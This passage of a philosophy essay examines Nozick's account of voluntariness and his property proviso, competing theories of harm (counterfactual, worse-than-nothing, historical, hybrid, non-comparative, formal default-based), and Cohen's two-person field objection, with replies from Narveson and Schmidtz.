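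Nozick accepted this dependence when he discussed voluntary choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought the last two still marry voluntarily, because everyone else had a right to choose as they did. He said the same of a worker who must take a job or starve. The worker chooses voluntarily if everyone whose actions narrowed the options acted voluntarily and within their rights.

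Zimmerman objects that this makes the question of coercion redundant. We would have to decide whether capitalists are entitled to what they own before we could say whether the wage bargain is coercive, and he thinks their entitlement is the only real issue. He also thinks that coercion is normally wrong because it undermines freedom, and that a moral condition gives a different and mistaken explanation. In an example from Kiener, a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot seems to coerce him just as a robber would, although the officer has a right to make the threat. And if we define coercion as wrongful, we can no longer explain what is wrong with the robber's threat by saying that it is coercive.

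Defenders of the moralised baseline reply that without it we cannot say when pressure makes someone's agreement invalid. Kiener contrasts an employer who tells a worker to do her job or lose it with one who tells her to sleep with him or lose it. She faces the same penalty in both cases, but only the second employer seems to coerce her. Philosophers who prefer a non-moral definition often admit that they too need a value judgement here, at least about whether her alternatives were bad enough.

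Deriving claims about coercion from claims about rights is also not circular, as long as the argument for the rights does not rely on the absence of coercion. It becomes circular when someone defends present holdings as the result of uncoerced bargains, and then calls the bargains uncoerced because everyone acted within their property rights. Nozick can avoid this circularity only by basing his view of the wage bargain on his account of original appropriation and on the baseline in the proviso.

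According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue in the claim. We could then use a moralised baseline to decide whether a contract binds the worker, and a non-moral one to describe how little freedom she had when she signed it.

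## The golf clubs that were never given: is a missed gain a harm?

Nozick tested particular takings, threats and bargains but never said what harm is in general. Among philosophers who have tried to, the most common view is the *counterfactual comparative account*. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, state it in one line: an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. The size of the harm is the difference between two levels of wellbeing:

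harm to S from event E = (S's wellbeing if E had not occurred) − (S's actual wellbeing)

If the result is negative, the event benefited S. If a burglary leaves me at 40 when I would otherwise have been at 55, it harmed me by 15.

The account is simple, and it applies in the same way to burglaries, diseases and earthquakes. It also gives sensible answers where a before-and-after comparison misleads, as with the relief programme that slowed a fall in wages. But the philosopher Ben Bradley raised this case against it. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them for himself. Suppose Robin's wellbeing is 5, and would have been 10 with the clubs. The account implies that Batman's decision harmed Robin by 5, but most people think Batman only failed to benefit him.

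Philosophers call this the omission problem, but it also arises when Batman acts. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman varies the case so that Batman gives the clubs to the Joker, and Batman still doesn't seem to have harmed Robin.

On this account, not every missed benefit is a harm. Carlson and colleagues describe a man, Clark, who considers giving Jimmy fifty dollars and decides not to. Without this decision, Clark might have kept dithering or forgotten about it, and Jimmy would still have had no money. In that case, the decision did not harm Jimmy. This defence works only if Jimmy's *not receiving* the fifty dollars isn't itself an event. If it were, Jimmy would have been better off without it, so it would have harmed him. By the same reasoning, even if Clark had given him the fifty, Jimmy's not receiving a thousand would have harmed him.

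On this account, the amount of harm in an economy therefore depends on what we count as an event. A parliament's vote to reject a bill is clearly an event, but it is much less clear that anything happened if nobody ever proposed the bill.

### Accepting that Batman harmed Robin

One reply is that Batman did harm Robin but did nothing wrong. Neil Feit, who defends the counterfactual account in *Bad Things* (2023), thinks we can harm people by failing to benefit them. We already count some missed gains as harms, such as the kidnapped model's lost prize, and we accept that some harms are innocent, such as the harm a debater does to an opponent by making a devastating point. Perhaps we hesitate to say Batman harmed Robin only because we hear the word "harm" as an accusation.

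But people care about harm partly because they think it counts against an action in a way that a missed benefit does not. Carlson argues in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* that the account is incompatible with the importance of harm, both for morality and for a person's own interests. A second golf case from Carlson and colleagues helps show why. Batman has bought two sets of clubs, one superb and one very good. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the superb one. Robin is much better off than before, yet on the counterfactual account the gift harmed him. If Batman had been less generous, and would otherwise have kept both sets, the same gift would have benefited Robin. It is hard to believe that Batman's generosity gives him a reason not to hand over the very good clubs.

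Feit responds that harm should have a smaller role in ethics than philosophers usually give it. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. Even if it succeeds, it is of limited use to someone who accuses an economic system of harm. Much of the accusation's force comes from the strict duty not to harm others. But if Batman harmed Robin, harms include many things that nobody has a strict duty to avoid, so a critic who shows that a policy harmed people in this sense has not yet shown that anyone owes them anything.

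Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, tries to keep the account without concluding that Batman does Robin harm. He distinguishes the existence of harm from someone's *doing* harm. Robin suffers a harm, but Batman does him harm only if Batman is causally or morally responsible for a *final* harm, one that is not harmful merely because it leads to another. Stubbing a toe is harmful because of the pain it causes, while the pain is a final harm. Batman's decision is harmful only because of what Robin then goes without. Klocksiem thinks Batman is too passive to have caused that lack, and Batman has broken no obligation. This distinction could be useful for evaluating economies, where people may be worse off because a policy is missing even though no particular official has harmed them.

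Carlson and colleagues reply that doing something that is a harm to Robin is harming him, just as giving a kick is kicking. They also ask what the final harm could be. Batman's decision causes Robin no pain. Robin keeps playing with his old clubs, but if he hadn't, he would probably have borrowed another set or stayed at home and been no better off. The best remaining candidate is Robin's *not being as happy* as he would have been with the new clubs. But if absences like this are events, people suffer harm every time they miss a benefit, a result the account avoided in Clark's case. Klocksiem's distinction doesn't help with the two sets of clubs either, because Batman plays a very active part in giving Robin the lesser set.

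### When something just as bad was coming

The counterfactual account counts too much as harm in the omission problem and too little in the *pre-emption problem*, where a second cause would have done the same damage or worse. For example, a house burns down just before a second fire arrives, or a furious man chokes a philosopher whom he would otherwise have dismembered. In Bradley's version, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Since the cannonball would have killed him anyway, the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

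Feit's solution is that events can harm people together. If neither fire had broken out, the owner would still have a house, so the two fires jointly harmed him even though neither did so alone. This partly helps, but it makes the fire that never reached the house as much a part of the harm as the one that burned it down. It helps less with the choking, because the dismemberment never happened, so there is no second event to combine with the first.

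Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the problem comes from a crude idea of causation. Under the counterfactual account, the only test is whether Batman would have lived without the heart attack. Beckers and colleagues propose holding some of the actual facts fixed when applying this test. Batman was already dead, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. We can treat the fires the same way. But the method requires a judgement about which facts to hold fixed, and they accept that people can disagree about how to model a case.

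Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, raises a more general objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that he would not have been. If he is right, the odd cases with cannonballs are a distraction, since the comparison usually has no definite answer. The problem seems especially serious for large economic changes. If a government had not passed a reform, it might have passed another, fallen from power or waited a year, and wages might have been different in each case.

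### If Batman had done nothing

Under Immerman's own proposal, the *worse than nothing account*, you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. This replaces the comparison with what would have happened without the act. If Batman had done nothing to Robin, Robin would have had no new clubs, so Batman does not harm him by keeping the clubs or by giving him the very good set instead of the superb one. If the furious man had done nothing to the philosopher, the philosopher would have gone about his day in peace, so the choking was a harm even though the man would otherwise have done something worse.

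Nathan Hanna offers a rival solution to the choking case. He compares the act with what would have happened if the agent had not acted on the same basic intention. Without an intention to hurt, the furious man would presumably have left the philosopher alone. Immerman answers with a version of the case in which the man also has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he hadn't tried to hurt the philosopher, he would have tried to help him with the bat, which would have been even worse, so on Hanna's view the choking is harmless. Immerman avoids this result by comparing the choking with no action at all.

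Immerman's account has more trouble when someone else would have done the damage. In a case from *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025), the philosopher asks the furious man for directions to the library, and the man chokes him. If the man had done nothing, the philosopher would have gone into the wrong building and met the man's brother, who would have choked him instead. The account implies that the first man did no harm. Johansson and Risberg find this implausible but admit it is not obviously unacceptable, because the philosopher was already on his way to the brother.

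They think another objection is fatal. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian, which lowers Brian's wellbeing by 10, and at the same time sings him a nice song, which raises it by 4. Brian ends up 6 below where he would have been if Alexander had done nothing to him, so on Immerman's account the singing harmed him. If instead the kick lowers Brian's wellbeing by 4 and the song raises it by 10, he ends up 6 above that baseline, so the kick did not harm him. Both verdicts seem absurd, and the ordinary counterfactual account avoids them by removing only one act at a time from the comparison.

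Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs. One compares the song with a case in which Alexander neither sings nor does anything else in its place. But he may only want to show that he can do two things at once. He would then not have kicked without singing, so the song would still count as a harm. Another repair compares singing and doing nothing else with doing nothing at all. But suppose someone injects a patient with two chemicals that cause great pleasure together and great pain separately. Each injection would then count as a harm, although the patient feels only pleasure.

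Governments and employers are usually in Alexander's position, because they do many things to the same people at once. Suppose a factory pays its workers well and poisons their water. If the wages outweigh the illness, Immerman's account implies that the poisoning does not harm them, which is plainly wrong. Johansson and Risberg allow that his baseline may suit the question of whether one party's *total effect* on another is harmful, though they find this question much less interesting. But people who ask whether an economic system harms those who live under it are often asking about its total effect, so the baseline may be more useful to them than to philosophers who want to classify single acts.

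Doing nothing can also be bad for someone who depends on you. If Bob adopts a dog and then neglects it, he leaves it no worse off than if he did nothing to it, because neglecting it is doing nothing to it. As with the drowning niece, Immerman calls this very wrong but not a harm. Nozick's researcher who withholds the drug would likewise harm nobody on this account, but that would not mean he acts well.

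### The patient who is kept ill

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, replaces the counterfactual baseline with a historical one, on which an event harms someone if and only if it makes them worse off than they were before. Robin had no new clubs before Batman's decision and has none after it, so the decision did not harm him. The owner lost his house to the first fire, so that fire harmed him, whatever the second would have done. Zhou can therefore handle both problems without asking what else might have happened. On his account, as on Perry's causal test, the doctor who slows a disease without stopping it does no harm.

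Zhou relies on everyday judgements about causes without committing himself to any theory of causation. He also means his account to cover harm *in some respect*, from which one could build an account of overall harm. This weakens Immerman's objection about the push that saves you from a car but skins your knee, because Zhou can agree that the push harmed your knee and leave the overall verdict open. But it isn't obvious how a historical baseline could produce the right overall verdict. You were alive and well before the push, so saving your life did not make you better off than before, and there seems to be no benefit to weigh against the injury to your knee.

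The historical baseline also gives awkward results for people who are already badly off. Suppose an illness leaves a patient's wellbeing at 20. Medicine on her bedside table would bring her to 80, but an enemy hides it and she stays at 20. Surely he has harmed her, though she is no worse off than before. On the counterfactual account he harms her by 60, and Immerman would agree, because she would have taken the medicine if the enemy had done nothing. A defender of the historical baseline could borrow Perry's answer about the kidnapped model and hold that the patient has lost an option. Zhou's *What it means to suffer harm* defends the historical view and responds to the general objection that someone can suffer harm without becoming worse off.

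Unruh's hybrid account covers the patient more directly, because it counts both losing wellbeing and being in a bad condition as harm. Her illness is a bad condition, so she suffers harm even if she doesn't get worse. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2024) uses two cases to show why neither part is enough alone. A child born with a painful condition because of a medicine his mother took before she was pregnant suffers harm, although he was never better off. An exceptional athlete who loses some of her ability after taking a drug is worse off than she was, but not badly off. Still, neither part covers some people. If a rival intercepts a letter offering me a wonderful job, and I stay in one I quite like, I have lost nothing I had before and I am not in a bad condition.

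Joseph Raz, quoted in Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, offers a moralised way to cover such cases. He thought people can also be harmed by being denied what is due to them, because they are then worse off than they *should* be. The enemy had no right to hide the medicine and the rival had no right to take the letter, so both did harm. Batman owed Robin nothing, so he did not harm him. This sorts the cases well, but it brings back the worry about circularity that any moralised baseline faces.

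### Doing without a single baseline

Seana Shiffrin denies that harm depends on comparison. On her view, to harm people is to impose conditions on them, such as pain, injury, disability or death, that conflict with what they want for their lives. Breaking someone's leg is therefore a harm even if someone else was about to break it. Robin is in no such condition, so Batman has not harmed him.

In Shiffrin's best-known case, a rich man flies over an island dropping gold cubes, each worth five million dollars, as gifts. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander is glad of the gold and may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he has suffered a harm he never agreed to. A comparison of total wellbeing leaves out this harm. On her view, people can therefore object to an injury even when the system that caused it has also made them rich.

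Her view is less persuasive for losses that leave someone comfortable. A thief who takes half of a billionaire's fortune seems to harm her, though she is uninjured and still richer than almost everyone. Appealing to her frustrated will doesn't distinguish the theft from Batman's decision, which also frustrates Robin's will if he had set his heart on the clubs. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, suggests that both the omission and pre-emption problems arise because our judgements about harm depend on assumptions about wellbeing that the counterfactual account leaves out. That would help explain why withholding food from a starving person seems so different from withholding golf clubs, even if the numerical shortfall is the same.

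Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the comparison but lets it vary with the situation. He thinks the counterfactual account fails because it applies the same test to every act. A situation raises a question about someone's interests, and only some possible acts are relevant to that question. This could explain several kinds of counterexample in the same way, including pre-emption and cases where an agent chooses among many options. In the choking case, for instance, the question is arguably whether the man will attack the philosopher or leave him in peace, which would make dismemberment irrelevant.

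The question a wage reform raises is much harder to identify. Its defenders might ask whether the government should have acted at all, while its critics might ask which of several affordable plans it should have chosen. If each side picks the question that suits it, they will still disagree about whether the reform harmed anyone.

Johansson and Risberg defend a plainer view in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, on which an event harms people if it has a negative influence on their wellbeing. They grant that this view may be less illuminating than its rivals. The view fits almost every case because it gives no way to identify a negative influence when people disagree about one. In a 2026 survey of the field, Zhou still finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm.

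### Defaults in formal definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), define harm mathematically for automated decisions, such as a program's choice of medical treatment. They pick a *default action* and ask how the person would have fared under it, given what actually happened. The harm is the expected value of max(0, U_default − U_actual), where U is the person's utility, or how good the outcome is for them. Cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero, so they do not cancel the harms. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive. But if the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second harms 10 percent of all patients, because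 half of the 20 percent it kills would have lived without it. The formula does not determine the default, so someone using it must still choose a baseline. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for measuring the harm of a medicine, and standard clinical practice for measuring the harm of negligence. If a doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies, the harm is zero by the first standard and may be large by the second.

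Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor may follow the guidelines and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, then under the formula the doctor does no harm. They use a default *level of wellbeing* instead. An act harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than the outcome of some alternative. Normally Robin's default is to have no new clubs. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has given his caddy Robin a new set every season, the default is to receive them, and Batman harms Robin by keeping them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

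Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, since people who disagree about harm can see what they disagree about. They imagine a hospital whose automated scanner is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares her death with what a human doctor would have done for her. The hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the better system. Defenders of an economic system often argue like the hospital. But expectations alone are a poor guide to the default, as Nozick's slave example shows. If people who have always had little expect little, very few acts would count as harming them under a default based on their expectations.

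Comparing options in pairs can cause another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a hypothetical choice between three ways of dealing with tuberculosis. They rank the outcomes from 1, death within a year, to 6, a full cure without side effects. The table shows how six typical patients would fare.

| Treatment | Outcomes for six patients |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
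| Strong antibiotics | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 |

We don't know which outcome each patient would have under each treatment. But however we match patients to outcomes, at least three of the six do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least three do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least four of the six would have done better with no treatment. Someone who ranked three economic systems by counting the people each would harm relative to another could likewise move from the first system to the second, then to the third, and then back to the first.

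Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare averages, which cannot produce a circular ranking. Here the average is 3.5 for every treatment. But averages let one person's gain offset another's loss, which is often what people object to when they accuse a system of harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an option can be better on average and still leave a large share of people worse off than they would have been under the alternative.

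### What the accounts imply about the worker

The worker from the opening example earned 10 before the reform and earns 12 now, but would have earned 18 under another feasible policy. Suppose the wage would have risen to 12 anyway if the government had done nothing. Whether the reform harmed the worker then depends partly on what the government would have done if it had not passed the reform.

| Account | If it would have done nothing | If it would have chosen the policy paying 18 |
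|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | neither harm nor benefit | harm of 6 |
| Worse than nothing | no harm | no harm |
| Causal, with a historical baseline | no harm | no harm |
| Non-comparative | harm only if the reform causes hardship | harm only if the reform causes hardship |
| Default level of wellbeing | no harm if the default is 12 | harm if the default is 18 and the reform caused the shortfall |

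In the second situation, Feit could accept that the reform harmed the worker but deny that this makes the reform wrong. Klocksiem could accept that the worker suffered a harm and ask whether the government was responsible for it. On Unruh's hybrid account, the worker has lost nothing but still suffers harm if life on 12 is bad enough. Thieme's verdict would depend on whether the question is about this reform or the choice between the two policies.

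Critics of an economic system are often in a harder position than the second column suggests. They usually think that the government *could* have adopted the better policy but admit that it never *would* have. In that case, the missing 6 is not a harm on the counterfactual, worse-than-nothing or historical account. To call it a harm, critics have to argue that the worker was owed 18, or that 18 is the right default for some other reason. They could instead drop the word "harm" and argue that a government does wrong when it fails to provide a large benefit it could easily have provided.

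## Two people and one field: Cohen's objection that the baseline is too low

Nozick's proviso compares owning a thing with only one alternative, in which the thing stays open to everyone. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, objects that other alternatives matter too, even if nobody was going to bring them about. He accepts, for the sake of argument, Nozick's claim that people own their bodies and abilities, but disputes the further claim that some people may take much larger shares of the earth than others.

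Cohen first explains why the proviso looks harmless. Suppose I fence off a public beach, pick up the litter every night and charge visitors a dollar a day. If they would all rather pay for the clean beach than use the dirty one for free, I satisfy the proviso, and they seem to have no complaint. But in Locke's example of a man drinking from a full river, nobody would be better off if he had drunk nothing, or even if he had given them the water, because they already have as much as they want. Visitors to my beach would be better off if I charged fifty cents, or if they had got together and cleaned it themselves, and Nozick's proviso doesn't take either possibility into account.

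### The field

Suppose A and B are the only people in the world, and they live off a field that neither owns. Each uses it without getting in the other's way. A grows 10 bushels of wheat a year and B grows 8. A then takes the whole field, or enough of it that B cannot live off the rest. A is a good organiser and divides up the work so that the field yields more. B has to accept the wage of 9 bushels that A offers, and A keeps 16.

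Cohen uses letters for the amounts. A goes from m to m + q, and B goes from n to n + p, where q is greater than p and p is at least zero. Here m is 10, n is 8, q is 6 and p is 1. The table adds three possible outcomes if B had taken the field first. In the row where B is the better organiser, r and s stand for any further gains, which I set at 2 and 8.

| What happens to the field | A gets | B gets |
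|---|---|---|
| A takes it (the actual case) | m + q = 16 | n + p = 9 |
| It stays in common use | m = 10 | n = 8 |
| B takes it and organises as well as A | m + p = 11 | n + q = 14 |
| B takes it and organises better than A | m + q + r = 18 | n + p + s = 17 |
| B takes it and organises worse than A | m = 10 | n = 8 |

Nozick's test uses only the first two rows. B has 9 and would have had 8 if the field had stayed in common use, so A's taking the field passes the test. But if B is as good an organiser as A, B could have had 14. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a first come, first served rule. Perhaps B thought of taking the field and held back out of concern for A. If so, A gains only by being more ruthless.

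If B is the better organiser, both would be better off with B in charge, but the proviso still allows A to keep the field and stop B from taking it over. Cohen concludes that Nozick's test protects takings that leave everyone worse off than they need to be.

In a further variant, A cannot organise anything. He takes the field, tells B to work out how to divide the labour, and then pays B the same 9 bushels to carry out the plan. B agrees because the alternative is starvation. B's plan produces all 7 extra bushels, and A keeps 6 of them. This still satisfies the proviso, so an owner can collect nearly all the gains from private property just by taking the land. Nozick's drug researcher could at least say that the drug would not exist without him, but A has no such defence, because the field was already there and B made the plan.

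One might reply that A could have made the same complaint if B had taken the field. If B had organised it as well as A, A would have got 11 bushels instead of 16. Satisfying both complaints would take 30 bushels, 14 for B and 16 for A, but the field yields only 25 whoever runs it. So B cannot be entitled to 14 just because B could have been first.

Cohen's objection requires only that an improvement from 8 to 9 does not settle whether B has a fair complaint, not that B is entitled to 14. For example, A and B could have agreed to divide the work without either taking the field. If they had shared the wheat equally, each would have had 12.5. Cohen thinks that they would then in effect have taken the field together, a form of socialism, and that Nozick had no good reason to leave this option out.

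### What the bushels leave out

Before A took the field, B decided how to spend the day, but now B takes orders. If this matters to B, we need to know how bad the loss of independence is before we can tell whether the taking satisfies even Nozick's proviso. If taking orders is as bad for B as losing two bushels, B has gone from 8 bushels to the equivalent of 7. Cohen finds it extraordinary that libertarians, who care so much about people running their own lives, tend to neglect this loss. But he counts only wheat in the rest of his argument, so that it does not depend on how much independence is worth.

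Cohen also points out that A may take the field against B's will. Nozick would not let a state tax people to pay for health insurance they do not want, even if all of them gained from it. Yet he lets A impose a new arrangement on B as long as B does not lose. Nozick could answer that the tax violates people's rights and A's taking does not. Cohen thinks this begs the question, because the proviso is supposed to help explain how anyone comes to have property rights.

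The philosopher Bas van der Vossen has proposed a version of the proviso centred on independence. As Spafford (2023) explains in *When ‘Enough and as Good’ is Not Good Enough*, this version forbids appropriation that leaves people *subjected*, meaning that their ability to exercise a right, such as the right to acquire property, depends on someone else's choice. A's taking of the field clearly fails this test, because B can now acquire wheat only if A agrees. But van der Vossen thinks people without land can be independent enough in an economy with many employers, since they can go elsewhere if one turns them away.

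Spafford argues that even many employers are not enough. Suppose X takes half the land, Y takes the other half, and Z arrives to find none left. If both are willing to hire Z, Z does not depend on either. But if X refused, Z would depend entirely on Y, so the proviso would forbid Y from taking the land. Whether Y may take land therefore depends on X's choice, which means X has subjected Y. Adding another employer only moves the problem back one person, much like Nozick's regress from Z to A. The argument is ingenious, but it treats Y's dependence on X as the same kind of problem as Z's need for a job. Someone who cares about independence because poor people have to obey their employers might not worry much about Y.

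### Did the field already belong to both of them?

If B is a worse organiser than A, B would have got only 8 by taking the field, so B cannot complain that taking it would have left B better off. Cohen argues that A's taking the field is still unjustified if the land belonged to both of them from the start.

Cohen distinguishes common ownership from joint ownership, which people often confuse. Under *common ownership*, nobody owns the land and anyone may use it. Under *joint ownership*, everyone owns it together and must agree on how to use it. If you and I jointly own a house, I can't wall off a third of it for myself without your agreement, even if the part I leave you is worth more than your share of the whole house was. Similarly, if A and B jointly own the field, B can refuse A's plan, even though it would raise B's income from 8 bushels to 9, and bargain for more. If B held out for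 half of the 7 extra bushels the plan produces, B would end up with 11.5.

Nozick assumed that the world starts out with no owners, so that anyone may take parts of it. Cohen complains that Nozick never argued for this assumption or even showed that he knew he needed it.

The usual reply is that joint ownership of the world gives everyone a veto over everyone else. People can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, if only a place to stand. If I need permission for everything I do, owning myself means little. Cohen accepts this and concludes that joint ownership cannot be combined with genuine self-ownership.

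Cohen thinks, however, that Nozick is in no position to press this objection. Someone who owns nothing also needs permission to use land or tools, and Nozick still regards such a person as a self-owner with no complaint. In the second part of *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) applies Nozick's low standard to a propertyless worker he calls Z. If Z's labour is worth buying, Z will probably earn more than he could have made in a world without owners. If nobody wants to hire him, he may die, but he would have died in that world too. The baseline gives Z no grievance in either case.

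Tristan Rogers, in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, grants that Z is no freer than a joint owner when there are only two people and one of them owns everything. But he argues that this changes as the population grows, because each additional property owner might hire Z, while each additional joint owner is another person whose permission one needs. This seems right if joint ownership requires everyone to agree, but it is less clear if a majority can decide, as when a town votes on how to use its park. Majority rule would make it easier for joint owners to act, but it would also weaken the veto that lets B bargain for more.

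Much of this debate concerns another of Cohen's examples, in which Able can produce food and Infirm cannot. Cohen argues that if they jointly own the land, Infirm's veto will lead them to share the surplus equally. Tom Palmer replies that Able could hold out for more by threatening not to work. *Self‐ and world‐ownership* (1998) responds that critics such as Palmer have misunderstood the example's role in Cohen's argument.

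The objection to joint ownership applies to only part of Cohen's case, whoever is right about Able and Infirm. Cohen needs joint ownership only to defend B's complaint when B is the worse organiser. When B is at least as good an organiser as A, B's complaint is about what he could have gained by taking an *unowned* field, which doesn't depend on joint ownership being workable.

### No proviso at all

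The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson avoids the argument about baselines by dropping the proviso. In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), he writes that if A gets to a thing first, it is no longer unpossessed, so B commits aggression by using it without A's permission. On this view, B's complaint about the field fails however B fares under A's ownership. In *On Original Appropriation* (2007), Vallentyne calls such positions radical right-libertarianism.

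Cohen (1998), in *Once more into the breach of self-ownership*, separates two arguments in Narveson's work and rejects both. The first, as Rogers sets it out, starts from the idea that owning something consists in having rights to do things with it. Because nobody has yet done anything with untouched nature, nobody has any rights in it, so no proviso limits what people may take. Cohen objects that this relies on the absurd principle that you have no right to do something unless you have done it or are already doing it. Rogers replies that the principle is meant only for first acquisition. You can inherit a house you have never seen, but somebody must once have done something to make the land theirs.

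The second argument is that people need property to protect their projects from interference. Cohen answers that a swimmer in an unowned pond needs others not to interfere with the swimming, but does not need to own the water. Rogers compares the swimmer to someone who sits down in a cinema. If two people want the same seat, the one who got there first may keep it. This is a sensible rule for cinemas, but it gives you only one seat for one film. A is more like someone who claims every seat in the building and then rents them out.

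Schmidtz's distinction in *The Institution of Property* between being at liberty to use something and having a right to exclude others reveals a more basic gap in Narveson's view. If nobody owns the field, A and B are both at liberty to use it, but neither has a right to keep the other out. By claiming the field, A tries to cancel B's liberty. The field's lack of an owner explains why A needed no one's consent to start farming there, but not why A can give B a new duty to stay away.

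Narveson answers Cohen's question about why B should accept first come, first served, but he does so by asking whether B had any claim on the field rather than whether B is worse off. This gives up the test that Cohen was criticising, so Narveson cannot help Nozick show that 8 is the right baseline for B. Dropping the proviso also means dropping Nozick's verdict about the only water hole in the desert. Rogers admits that such cases are a weak point in libertarian theory, though he thinks they are unlikely to arise in practice.

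Anthony de Jasay, writing for Econlib, rejects Locke's proviso because it would make all ownership begin with a kind of original sin. Like Rothbard's objection that every taking leaves less for others, his applies only to the strict version of the proviso, not to Nozick's.

### From the field to capitalism

Cohen reads Nozick's question about private property as a whole as roughly whether people without capital are better off than they would have been if capitalism had never developed. Nozick thought they were, because private property is so productive. The economist Hal Varian replied that market socialism could be even more productive under certain conditions. If we may compare capitalism only with a world without owners, Varian's reply is irrelevant. Cohen thinks this shows how arbitrary the restriction is. Capitalism might easily do better than unorganised common use and still do worse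 than some organised alternative.

Cohen adds that Nozick's defence of property depends on facts about what different economies produce. If Nozick's proviso requires that nobody be worse off, he needs some of the same uncertain forecasts that trouble utilitarians, though people often admire his theory because it seems to rest on rights and avoid such forecasts.

Cohen acknowledges that raising the baseline creates a difficulty. Suppose we require that nobody be worse off than they would be under any alternative we have no good reason to ignore. In another context, Cohen gives the following figures for how three people would fare in two societies.

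| Person | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 10 | 10 |
| Jill | 8 | 5 |
| Mary | 6 | 9 |

The first society fails the test because Mary would do better in the second, and the second fails because Jill would do better in the first. Cohen concludes that every economic system, not only capitalism, would almost certainly fail a proviso this strong. He therefore recommends giving up this way of judging them.

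One replacement he considers is John Rawls's *difference principle*, which compares the worst-off position in each system, whoever occupies it. Here the worst-off person has 6 in the first society and 5 in the second, so the principle favours the first. Mary might still complain that she would have 9 in the second, but one could reply that Jill would then have only 5. Some arrangement can always satisfy this principle, but perhaps none can satisfy the strong proviso.

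Cohen's argument therefore damages Nozick's claim that capitalism passes the right test, but it does not show that capitalism harms the people at the bottom. To show that, we would need to know which alternatives count. Cohen thinks it would be arbitrary to leave out organised forms of socialism, but not arbitrary to leave out a society in which everyone is the slave of the tallest person. He gives no general rule for the cases in between. Cohen tells us how well B would have organised the work on the field, but we have no such information about an economy nobody has tried.

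### What latecomers gain

Schmidtz argues that philosophers who complain that every taking leaves less for others forget what happens afterwards. When people take land and work it, there is less left to appropriate but far more to buy and use. He asks whether we would want to change places with the English settlers who reached Jamestown in 1607. The poorest among us, he writes, live several decades longer than they did, so if anyone deserves compensation, it is the people who got there first.

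Schmidtz also argues that leaving things in common often destroys them. On coral reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, some people fish by pouring bleach into the water, which kills the reef as well as the fish. Someone who refuses to do this leaves the reef to the next person with bleach rather than to his children. To save the reef, somebody has to be able to keep others out. By contrast, the Cayman Turtle Farm raised green turtles in captivity when there may have been only a few thousand left in the wild. More than half of its hatchlings survived to adulthood, compared with perhaps one in a thousand in the wild. Schmidtz concludes that the proviso requires people to take scarce resources out of common use, rather than merely allowing them to.

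This argument could change the second row of the table. If A and B would exhaust the soil under common use, their 10 and 8 might fall to 5 and 4, which would make A's taking look much better. But Cohen had already assumed that B gains something from A's taking, and asked why we should compare it only with common use. Schmidtz says that when people complain about an appropriation, we should ask "compared to what?" He then suggests comparing it with the commons as it was, as it is and as it will be. Cohen had in mind a comparison with somebody else, or everybody together, controlling the field, which Schmidtz's list leaves out.

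Schmidtz also does not claim to show that private ownership is best. He defends the right to exclude, which communes and national parks also claim, and says it is secondary whether fishermen protect a reef as individuals or as a group. His argument is a good reply to someone who wants the field to stay unowned, but it leaves open whether A, B, or both should own it.

Schmidtz comes closer to meeting Cohen's objection when he distinguishes justifying a game from justifying a move in it. A's taking the field may look arbitrary by itself, but Schmidtz cites Carol Rose's argument that a rule of first possession encourages people to discover things and gives them less to fight about. B could then have a reason to accept the rule even though A did nothing to deserve the field. However, a rule that gave the field to whoever arrived first but made them share the gains might have the same advantages.

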